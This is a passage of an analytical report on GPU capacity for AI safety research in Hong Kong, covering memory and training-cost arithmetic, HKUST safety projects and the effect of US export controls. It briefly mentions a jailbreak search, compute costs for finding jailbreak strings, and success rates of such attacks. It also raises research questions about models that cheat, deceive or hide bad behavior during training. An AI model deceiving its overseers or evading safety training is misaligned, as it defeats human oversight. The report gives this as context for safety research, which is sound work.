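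Real training jobs often need far more than the minimum. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes safety training on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. The researchers used four GPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 64 of the same GPUs for models with 70 or 72 billion, solely to have enough memory. That is between two and four times the minimum in the table. Part of the difference comes from their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and normally keeps a frozen copy of the original model in memory for comparison.

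The larger jobs took the equivalent of 1.3 to 10.2 hours on a single H100. Spread over 64 GPUs, even the longest would take about ten minutes. A Hong Kong group repeating this work would need many GPUs at once, but only briefly, so a shared cluster would suit it better than its own server or a monthly rental.

### The largest model each machine can hold

Dividing a machine's GPU memory in gigabytes by 2 gives the largest model, in billions of parameters, that it can hold at 16 bits. Dividing by 0.5 gives the largest it can hold at 4 bits, and dividing by 16 gives the largest it can fully fine-tune.

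| Hardware | GPU memory | Run at 16 bits | Run at 4 bits | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4080 Super gaming card | 16 GB | 8 billion | 32 billion | 1 billion |
| L40S card | 48 GB | 24 billion | 96 billion | 3 billion |
| One H800 | 80 GB | 40 billion | 160 billion | 5 billion |
| Eight H800s (one server) | 640 GB | 320 billion | 1.3 trillion | 40 billion |
| 80 H800s (normal maximum for a subsidized Cyberport project) | 6,400 GB | 3.2 trillion | 12.8 trillion | 400 billion |
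| 96 H800s (limit for one SuperPOD account) | 7,680 GB | 3.8 trillion | 15.4 trillion | 480 billion |
| 440 H800s (the whole SuperPOD) | 35,200 GB | 17.6 trillion | 70.4 trillion | 2.2 trillion |

If full fine-tuning takes two to four times the minimum memory, as it did on MareNostrum 5, one server can handle models with about 10 to 20 billion parameters. Researchers can fit larger models by using an optimizer that stores its running averages at 8 bits, which reduces the minimum from 16 bytes per parameter to about 10.

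White-box research can take little more memory than running the model, if researchers choose carefully what to record. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning on a narrow task can undo a model's safety training, used Qwen2.5 models with about 32 billion parameters. Each takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits on one 80-gigabyte A100. One experiment computed 800 gradients, each for a single set of about 26 million weights near the end of the model. At 16 bits, a gradient for the whole model would have taken up another 64 gigabytes and would not have fitted on the card alongside the model.

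Some of the study's experiments compared three models and used three A100s. According to the paper, one card would be enough if the researchers loaded the models one at a time. A Hong Kong lab with a single A100 or H800 could therefore do the same kind of research on models of this size, though more slowly.

### How long training takes

Memory determines whether a job can run at all. To estimate how long it will take, researchers use a simple rule for the number of operations:

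operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients takes about four more. For models like DeepSeek's, the rule counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token.

An H800 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but training programs often achieve around 40 percent of that. At this rate, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each takes about 20 minutes of GPU time. Training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens takes about ten and a half hours on eight H800s, which is manageable for many labs. But useful small models were trained for much longer. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, which would take the whole SuperPOD 48 days.

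Running a model takes only the first two of the six operations, but safety tests may run it many times. The jailbreak search described earlier runs the model 256,000 times to produce one string. If each run processes 100 tokens, the search takes about 17 minutes on one H800 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Finding a string for each of 520 harmful requests would take 150 GPU-hours, or 19 hours on a server with eight GPUs. The same test on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, or nearly a week on that server.

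Safety testing can use more electricity than training. In the MareNostrum 5 experiments, the evaluations used 1,524 kilowatt-hours and the training runs used 735.

### Could the SuperPOD train GPT-3 in an hour?

Even at its theoretical maximum speed, the SuperPOD would need more than eight days to train GPT-3, not the hour that HKUST still gave on its website in May 2026. A realistic estimate is about three weeks. OpenAI trained the model's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens:

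6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

At 40 percent efficiency, 440 H800s perform about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would need 21 days. To finish in an hour, HKUST would need about 220,000 H800s.

The one-hour figure may refer to a benchmark. MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests for AI hardware, had a GPT-3 test that covered only part of the original training data, according to DailyAI's *Nvidia sets new AI training records in MLPerf benchmarks* (2023). The Decoder put that part at 1 billion tokens. Nvidia's Eos supercomputer, with 10,752 H100s, completed the test in 3.9 minutes. At the same speed per chip, 440 chips would need about 95 minutes. That is close enough to an hour to make the benchmark a plausible explanation, but HKUST does not name one.

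The benchmark result also supports the three-week estimate. At that speed, 440 chips would take about 20 days to train on 300 billion tokens instead of 1 billion. Eos, which has 24 times as many chips as the SuperPOD, would need more than 19 hours.

Later models took much more computation to train. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for its training, ten times as many as for GPT-3. With no other users, the SuperPOD would need 264 days to provide the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported using.

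### What HKUST's safety researchers have trained

The table lists the three projects found by a keyword search for Hong Kong-led papers on language model safety that state their hardware or model sizes. All are from HKUST, which has more H800s than any other university in the city is known to have, so they are weak evidence of practice elsewhere. There is no known count of Hong Kong safety papers that omit their hardware.

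| Project (2025) | Task | Largest model trained | Largest model queried | GPUs | Outside partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context Reasoner | Judging whether actions comply with privacy and AI laws | 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 8 H800s | South China University of Technology; Huawei |
| GSPR | Detecting unsafe prompts and answers | 8 billion | GPT-5, size not published | 8 H800s | National University of Singapore; South China University of Technology; Beihang University; Modeio.ai |
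| HKGAI-V1 | Aligning a general-purpose model with local values | 685 billion | GPT-4o, size not published | Unconfirmed | Government-funded center with several universities |

None of the three mainly studies a model's internals. Other Hong Kong groups work on different problems, sometimes with similar hardware. For example, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used eight H800s to study how to make a model forget private or harmful information. The University of Macau led the project, with coauthors at Hong Kong Baptist University.

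#### Context Reasoner

In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenThinker-7B to judge whether a described action was allowed under European privacy law, the EU AI Act or American health privacy law. They collected worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model nearly a hundred times larger, and trained the smaller model on the 5,080 that passed their checks.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training program makes high-scoring ones more likely, with correct judgments scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. The finished model was right in 88.3 percent of test cases, compared with 79.7 percent for OpenThinker-7B before this training and 86.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. A lab with one server can therefore match a very large model on a narrow task if it has access to the larger model's answers.

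Nearly all of the gain came from the first stage, which reached 87.4 percent before any reinforcement learning. This helps groups with little hardware, because learning from worked examples takes much less memory and time than reinforcement learning.

#### GSPR

A guardrail is a separate model that screens a chatbot's prompts and answers. Most guardrails learn one fixed list of forbidden topics. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail that reads the list along with each prompt, so an operator can change the rules without retraining it. Their training data covered 19 lists with 167 rules in total.

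The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,383 worked examples. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on these examples, then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. On test sets related to the training data, the 8-billion-parameter guardrail correctly told safe from unsafe content 86.4 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for GPT-5. It also named the right rule in 77.9 percent of cases, compared with 75.4 percent for GPT-5.

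Training took about 40 GPU-days, or five days on eight H800s, which would cost HK$57,600 at the Science Park's daily rate. The paper lists needing a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs as a limitation because it is expensive, though large AI companies use thousands of such servers.

Ordinary academic collaboration could also complicate a future purchase. One of the project's coauthors works at Beihang University, whose staff would not be allowed to remotely access any H200s that HKUST bought under the January 2026 policy.

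#### HKGAI-V1

HKGAI-V1 is the exception in size. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), a government-funded joint-university venture led by HKUST, built it by fully fine-tuning a DeepSeek model. A legislator noted in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ7* that the center released it in February 2025.

At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of a model with 685 billion parameters needs about 11 terabytes of memory, or at least 137 cards with 80 gigabytes each. That exceeds both the limit for one SuperPOD account and the normal maximum for a subsidized Cyberport project. Unless HKGAI used methods that greatly reduce memory use, it must have had computing power that an ordinary research group cannot get.

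*HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the model of the same name with questions on sensitive Hong Kong issues. Human evaluators rated 79 percent of its answers safe, compared with 10.7 percent of ChatGPT's. But the paper defined safety to include neutrality and compliance with mainland and Hong Kong law, so the score partly measures conformity with local political limits. On attacks that tried to get around the models' instructions, 16.5 percent of HKGAI-V1's answers were unsafe, compared with 8 percent for ChatGPT and 6 percent for Kimi, a Chinese chatbot.

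Han and colleagues suggest that teaching the model local values may have created new weaknesses. To test this properly, another group would have to fine-tune the same model with and without that training and attack both versions. Few universities anywhere could do this with a model of this size. A group could run the test on an 8-billion-parameter model with one server, but the result might not hold for the larger model.

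### Why labs train smaller models than their GPUs can hold

On paper, eight H800s can hold a model with 40 billion parameters for full fine-tuning, five times the size of the models that the two smaller projects trained. Reinforcement learning explains part of the gap. Context Reasoner used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an answer will score. It also usually keeps a frozen copy of the original model so that the trained one doesn't drift too far from it. If all three have 7 billion parameters, the minimum is:

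112 + 112 + 14 = 238 gigabytes

The program also needs memory for intermediate results and for generating answers, so eight 80-gigabyte cards are enough, with some room to spare. GSPR used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves memory because it has no critic. The model still has to write many answers, since GRPO has it answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

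Another reason is that a paper needs more than one trained model. The GSPR team trained five versions of each of its two base models, including one with a competing method, to find out which parts of its own method mattered. A lab that used its whole budget on one large model could not make these comparisons. Reviewers also tend to expect results on the same small Qwen and Llama models that earlier papers used.

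A lab with one server could work with somewhat larger models than these projects did, especially for supervised fine-tuning or LoRA. Whether it should depends on the research question. A guardrail has to be small because it runs alongside another model and adds to the computing needed for every answer, so training an 8-billion-parameter one makes sense even with unlimited hardware. A study of whether larger models are better at hiding bad behavior needs models of several sizes, including large ones.

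### Computing power from companies and other partners

Outside partners can provide hardware that a university lacks, but it is often hard to tell from a paper who owned the GPUs. Three of Context Reasoner's authors, for instance, work at Huawei. The project used Nvidia H800s, which suppliers could not lawfully have sold to Huawei without a US license, so the chips more likely belonged to HKUST or a rental provider. Four of GSPR's authors list both HKUST and the company Modeio.ai as affiliations, but this doesn't show that Modeio.ai supplied hardware.

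Students may also get access to more GPUs through an internship or joint project with a company, but usually only until it ends. The company may want to approve the paper before publication, which would be a particular problem for research that exposes weaknesses in the company's own models.

Huawei worked with three research institutions in Shenzhen, including the Harbin Institute of Technology's campus there, to continue training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the team updated every parameter. A Hong Kong university that joined such a project could train at a scale it could not manage alone, but would also face the legal risk that BIS attaches to using these chips.

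Another approach is to combine smaller machines. Yang Hongxia, a professor at PolyU, has developed a way to merge small specialized models into one stronger model. In PolyU's *Fusing small domain-specific models into a single powerful one*, Yang proposes using computing centers at Cyberport, the Science Park and Zhejiang Lab on the mainland, with different kinds of chips and even entry-level GPUs. Yang's work is not a safety project, and merging models would not help a lab study the internals of a single very large one.

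### Which safety questions need more computing power

Some safety questions concern what a model learns during its original training, and researchers cannot answer them by fine-tuning a finished model. To test whether removing dangerous biology from the training data makes a model safer, for example, a lab has to train at least two models, one with the material and one without. If each model has 7 billion parameters and trains on 500 billion tokens, the pair would take about 29,500 H800-hours. That is 13 days on 96 GPUs or five months on a single server.

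Repeating an experiment to rule out chance multiplies the computing time it needs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared fifty training runs to see how stable the results were, using computing power from the company StabilityAI. Fifty runs of a 400-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would take about 25,000 H800-hours, even though each trained model would fit on a gaming card.

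Midtraining, a stage between the original training and fine-tuning, takes less computing power than the original training but still a lot. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens would take eight H800s about nine days, and a study needs several such runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute with making the work possible by providing access to Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the researchers free use of their models to generate data and judge answers.

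HKUST's SuperPOD is large enough for experiments like these, but it is shared, and a lab would find it hard to get so much of the machine for long enough and to pay for it. For groups at other universities, a subsidized Cyberport project with 80 H800s is the most realistic local option, although Cyberport's upload rules would make it hard to change code often.

Large-scale reinforcement learning is harder. Researchers want to know whether a capable model learns to cheat or deceive during long training on difficult tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not be capable enough to show this. Training a 70-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a frozen copy of the original takes at least 1,260 gigabytes of memory, or 16 cards, and probably several times that in practice. DeepSeek-V4 Pro would need at least 360 of the SuperPOD's 440 GPUs before the program generated any answers. Training would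 also take longer, because a model working through a long task may write tens of thousands of tokens per attempt, while GSPR's finished guardrails write fewer than 80 words on average.

Labs can study the largest open-weight models in more limited ways. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V4 Pro fits on two servers with eight H800s each, so a group could test its refusals or record some of its activations. The group could also use LoRA to check whether a small amount of harmful training removes the model's safeguards, though not whether full fine-tuning would.

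More GPUs would not help with white-box research on closed models such as GPT-5, because only the companies that own them, and any outsiders they give access to, can examine the models' internals.

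## How much of the limit comes from export controls?

Export controls explain only a small part of why an ordinary Hong Kong safety lab has few GPUs. Academic researchers in countries without such controls typically use about four GPUs at a time, mainly because budgets are limited and machines are shared. The controls matter more for large clusters of the newest chips, which Hong Kong universities can't buy even when they have the money. They also make it harder for a lab to buy a fast server, which can cost much less over several years than renting one.

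### What each cause predicts

| Possible main cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Export controls | Hong Kong universities fall behind similar ones elsewhere after the cutoffs of 2022 and 2023, especially in new data-center chips, however much money they have |
| Budgets and chip prices | Universities under the same rules own very different amounts, labs outside China are short of GPUs too, and some available chips sit idle until the price falls |
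| Power and space | Universities have the money and permission to buy chips but have to wait for a building |
| Shared use | A lab gets few GPUs even if its university owns hundreds, and waits longest before deadlines |

These causes can reinforce one another. For example, an export control that makes a chip scarce also raises its price, so the control may be an indirect reason that a lab cannot afford the chip.

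### The ordinary lab

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions around the world about the hardware they could use for an experiment. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Several complained about queues, and one reported waits of two to three days.

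Published papers suggest similar numbers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs in papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. The true figure may be higher. Of the 140 first authors who both published a number and gave one to the researchers, 46 percent had used more GPUs than their paper reported.

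*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that stated how many GPUs they used, 36 percent used one or two and 12 percent used nine or more. The median hardware could perform 1,248 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as four A100s.

Two of the HKUST safety projects described earlier used eight H800s, whose combined rated speed is more than six times that. These projects don't represent the whole city, but they show that a safety group at HKUST can work with more hardware than most published research uses, despite the controls.

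Differences between Hong Kong's universities also suggest that budgets and priorities limit their computing power. HKUST's SuperPOD has 440 GPUs and CUHK's central cluster has 14, although both universities face the same US rules. City University's cluster had eight A100s when it launched in 2020, although no US rule limited how many the university could buy at the time.

Chips do not seem to have been the main shortage in early 2025. HKUST was offering discounts to attract users to the SuperPOD, and Cyberport's center has had spare capacity on average since it opened, so some capacity was available to groups that could pay for it and accept the conditions. By December 2025 the SuperPOD was busy, so the shortage of chips may matter more now.

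American universities also have money problems. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computer science, made about 20 percent fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year. The share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. In the latest year of a survey of computing departments, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but hardly changed at the 25th. According to CMSWire, US universities also struggle to find enough space and cooling for AI servers.

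Universities outside Hong Kong also use old chips. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) describes A100s as the main GPUs in Australian university clusters in 2024, with V100s still in use. Australian universities could buy newer chips without the restrictions that Hong Kong faces. They had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users. HKUST's two clusters have 580 GPUs in total, which would match that ratio if they had about 1,630 active users, but no count of their users is public.

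### What the controls cost a lab that wants its own server

The controls still affect which hardware an ordinary lab can own. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with four H100s at $130,000 in 2024, so eight H100s would cost an American lab about $260,000. A Hong Kong lab would need a US license to buy them. If it rented eight H800s at the Science Park instead, it would pay HK$115,200 a month, or about $886,000 over five years.

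The rent would exceed the American purchase price after about 18 months. An owner also pays for electricity, cooling and repairs, so the break-even point comes later than that. A group that needs eight fast GPUs for only a few weeks a year would spend less by renting in either country. The controls add the most cost for a lab that could keep a server busy for years.

The rental price does not suggest a severe shortage. The Science Park's monthly rate works out to about $2.60 per GPU-hour, within the range that foreign clouds charged for an H100 in 2025. Since HKSTP is a public corporation, its price may not reflect what a private owner could charge.

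### The largest clusters

The gap is clearer among the largest machines. Texas A&M University System's *Hardware Specifications* lists 760 H200s, of which 720 are available for jobs. The H200 has the same TPP as the H800s in HKUST's SuperPOD, so the Texas cluster is about 1.7 times as fast on paper. It also has three times as much GPU memory.

However, the Texas A&M system includes about a dozen universities. If they shared the cluster equally, each would have about 63 H200s, while HKUST has its 440 H800s to itself. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US workshop report, describes a typical shared campus cluster as having a few hundred data-center GPUs. By that standard, HKUST's SuperPOD is large, HKU's central cluster is somewhat small and CUHK's is very small.

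The table also includes clusters in Taiwan, Singapore and Illinois from State of AI's *Compute Index*.

| Cluster | GPUs | Year Nvidia introduced the chip | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano4, Taiwan | 1,760 H200 | 2023 | National |
| Texas A&M University System | 760 H200 | 2023 | About a dozen universities |
| DeltaAI, University of Illinois | 608 GH200 | 2023 | US researchers |
| HKUST SuperPOD | 440 H800 | 2023 | One university |
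| ASPIRE 2A+, Singapore | 320 H100 | 2022 | National |
| HKU HPC2021 | 169, mostly L40S | 2017 to 2023 | One university |
| CUHK Central Cluster | 12 V100, 2 P100 | 2016 and 2017 | One university |

Singapore's ASPIRE 2A+ has fewer GPUs than the SuperPOD, although Singapore did not face Hong Kong's restrictions when it built the machine. A place can therefore end up with a fairly small academic cluster even without those restrictions. Singapore may have other clusters for researchers, so Hong Kong does not necessarily have more computing power overall.

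The effect of the controls is clearer in what universities have bought recently. Taiwan's H200s went into regular service in July 2026. No Hong Kong university is publicly known to own an H200, and HKUST's 48 workstation cards are the only known recent addition to the city's main university clusters. HKUST might have chosen those cards even without the controls. But it bought 440 of Nvidia's fastest available chips in 2023, so it would probably have bought at least some newer ones by now if it could buy them freely.

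A lack of money is a less convincing explanation at this scale. At the earlier example price of $30,000 each, enough H200s to replace the SuperPOD's chips would cost about 3 percent of the budget for the government's AI Subsidy Scheme. The whole budget would buy about 12,800 H200s, not counting servers, networks and buildings. Government-backed buyers have also turned toward Chinese chips, as we would expect if they had money but could not easily get Nvidia's latest products. Space may have been part of the problem at HKUST, which planned to finish its new data center only this year.

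It is less clear how much a smaller cluster harms research. Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the hardware capacity ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, after adjusting for factors such as topic, year and team size. This suggests that a group limited to eight GPUs can still do influential work. But citation comparisons leave out the large experiments that researchers were unable to run.

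### Restricted chips at mainland universities

Mainland universities fall under the same US chip rules as Hong Kong's, yet some have continued to buy restricted Nvidia chips. The Reuters investigation *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) examined 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military aircraft and missile research and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s for its management school in October. Beihang University, also on the list, bought four A800s in April.

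CNN counted at least six blacklisted Chinese universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Universities without a prominent military role have also bought them. Baptista found that Shenzhen University had bought three H100s and that Wuhan University of Technology had bought one H100 and four A100s.

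The purchases are small. Those for which Baptista gives a number of chips total 20, as many as two and a half ordinary AI servers hold. Mainland universities also bought in small lots before the controls. A Reuters review carried by the Cyprus Mail in September 2022 found that Tsinghua University, one of the richest in China, had spent over $400,000 on two Nvidia machines with four A100s each. Small orders are weak evidence that the controls are working, because budgets alone could explain them.

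The prices are better evidence of the controls' effect. Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 for each H200, twice the price in the earlier example. Shenzhen University paid about $36,000 for each H100, only slightly more than the 2024 American price. Wuhan's A100s cost about $12,000 each, roughly what Jinan University in Guangdong had paid in August 2022, although chips normally lose much of their value over four years. The markup seems to be largest on the newest chips, but a few orders with different warranties and suppliers are not enough to be sure.

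Renting was cheap. One contract offered the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences H800s for 10 yuan (about HK$11) an hour each, little more than half the Science Park's monthly rate. Northwestern Polytechnical paid 441,700 yuan for seven months' access to eight H200s, or about 11 yuan an hour per chip if it had exclusive use of them around the clock.

#### What the procurement records prove

An award notice shows that a public institution chose a supplier for a named product at a certain price, but not that the chips arrived. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out that the Northwestern Polytechnical notice does not confirm that the H200s were delivered or where they came from. Baptista notes that Chinese law requires procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order, which makes delivery likely but not certain.

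A tender is weaker evidence of a purchase than an award because it only shows that an institution wants to buy. *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent*, a repost of another Reuters review, describes dozens of universities and institutes that had "bought or sought to acquire" H200s. That phrase covers both completed purchases and tenders that may have failed. Of the four examples that C4ADS published, only one is an awarded contract for a named AI chip, an order for four A100s by a state research institute. Shanghai Maritime University's was still a tender, and the other two were for networking equipment and a facial recognition server.

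The records also give little evidence of who broke US law, or when. An A800 could have entered China lawfully before October 2023, though reselling it later could still require a license. Lawful entry is harder to explain for H100s, because the US license requirement took effect before Nvidia began shipping them in volume. Rented chips may have been in another country, where a customer could generally use them without a US license before November 2026.

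Hong Kong universities do not appear in these records, so the records are not evidence about them. A mainland university with military ties and a place on the Entity List also risks little further penalty from US authorities if it violates the controls. A Hong Kong university with American coauthors, exchange programs and software contracts could lose them, so the controls may restrict it more in practice than they restrict some mainland universities.

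The controls also do not seem to have kept Chinese researchers out of large-scale work. Chen and colleagues found that 30.4 percent of papers involving China were in the top fifth of each year's papers by hardware capacity, the highest share of any country or region they compared. That figure includes papers from companies, which often have far more GPUs than universities, and Chen and colleagues do not give a separate result for Hong Kong.

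### Military links and the case for restricting universities

US officials defend the controls on national security grounds, much as they did when they ended Hong Kong's separate treatment in 2020. In November 2026, BIS said it wanted to prevent the use of sensitive technologies against US security while promoting their legitimate sale, according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

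The US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia reports in *What's Hong Kong's role in China's hi-tech military plans?* that at least four of the city's universities have worked on satellites or related technology with possible military uses. HKUST worked on a satellite with Changguang Satellite Technology, a company the European Union later sanctioned for supporting Russia's military industry. The broadcaster also reports that PolyU agreed to set up a laboratory with Nationstar Aerospace, which is under US sanctions. A Taiwanese researcher, Shu Hsiao-huang, told the broadcaster that China also uses companies registered in Hong Kong to obtain supplies.

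These links give an American exporter a reason to check who will use a server, but they are weaker evidence about AI chips. Radio Free Asia describes no case of a Hong Kong university giving GPUs to the Chinese military, and some of its examples, such as lunar probes and an astronomy satellite, also have obvious scientific purposes. The universities declined to give the broadcaster details of the projects' funding.

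Hong Kong and Chinese officials call US technology restrictions harmful and politically motivated. In October 2024, the US Treasury limited American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, said the measure would damage global supply chains. He had warned that the United States would "reap what it sows", according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s AI efforts connect China and rest of the world* (2024). China Daily (2024) reported that members of the city's largest political party protested outside the US consulate. These statements were about investment, so they do not show how officials think the chip rules have affected universities.

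A separate objection is that the controls hurt people they were not meant to target. Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* reported that the chip rules would harm civilian researchers, especially in AI. Experts quoted in the news agency AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that tighter restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

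### What have Hong Kong academics said?

No Hong Kong academic is publicly known to have described in English how the chip controls have affected their own research. Some may have done so in Chinese.

Academics in the city have commented on other US measures. In April 2019, before Hong Kong lost its separate treatment, PolyU said that tighter vetting by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could delay joint projects, as Ng reported in the South China Morning Post. In June 2020 Naubahar Sharif, a public policy scholar at HKUST, said the loss of special status might discourage foreign start-ups, according to HKUST IEMS, a research institute at the university. In 2024 scientists worried about a US order on sharing bulk data, according to a headline quoted in CUHK Law's *Prof. Stuart HARGREAVES was quoted in SCMP's article* (2024).

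Academics were willing to speak about these measures but apparently not about chips, which could mean that most of them notice the controls less than queues and costs. But they may also avoid the subject because it is politically sensitive or they do not want suppliers to look more closely at their orders. A survey asking Hong Kong labs which experiments they had dropped, and why, would be much better evidence.

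### Should safety research be exempt?

One possible remedy is to let safety researchers buy restricted chips without a license, or with a presumption of approval. One argument for this is that a jailbreak discovered in Hong Kong can help developers protect users everywhere, including in the United States. Another is that an AI safety lab with eight H200s could not train a model anywhere near the most advanced ones. The exemption could therefore cover only a small number of chips, and only for groups that publish their results.

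The main objection to exempting safety research is that the same chips and skills have other uses. A server that tests jailbreak defenses can just as easily run other programs, and a published attack can help people who want to misuse a model. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recognize illegal requests, but also to write better code or plan a cyberattack. BIS would also find it hard to decide what counts as safety research. HKGAI-V1's definition of safety, for example, included compliance with mainland and Hong Kong law, and US officials would be unlikely to exempt work on that.

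Enforcement would be difficult too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the January rule for H200s will depend on how well the United States can audit chips once they are in China, where it has little leverage. Such checks may be easier in Hong Kong than on the mainland because BIS has an officer in the city, but an inspector who confirms a server's location still cannot tell what it has been used for.

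Giving researchers computing time instead of chips would avoid some of these problems. The hardware would stay in a data center abroad, and the operator could limit each account and close it if a group broke the terms. The UK AI Security Institute has provided access to a British supercomputer for safety research. In the United States, a national pilot program supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. Hao and colleagues recommend shared, affordable computing for researchers with few resources, though not specifically for safety work or for Hong Kong.

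Free computing time would also help more labs than an exemption. A license does not help a group that cannot afford the server, and most groups are short of money before they reach the limits set by export controls. An exemption would mainly benefit well-funded universities that want to own large clusters. However, free computing time would leave researchers dependent on a foreign provider, which might require access to monitor their experiments.
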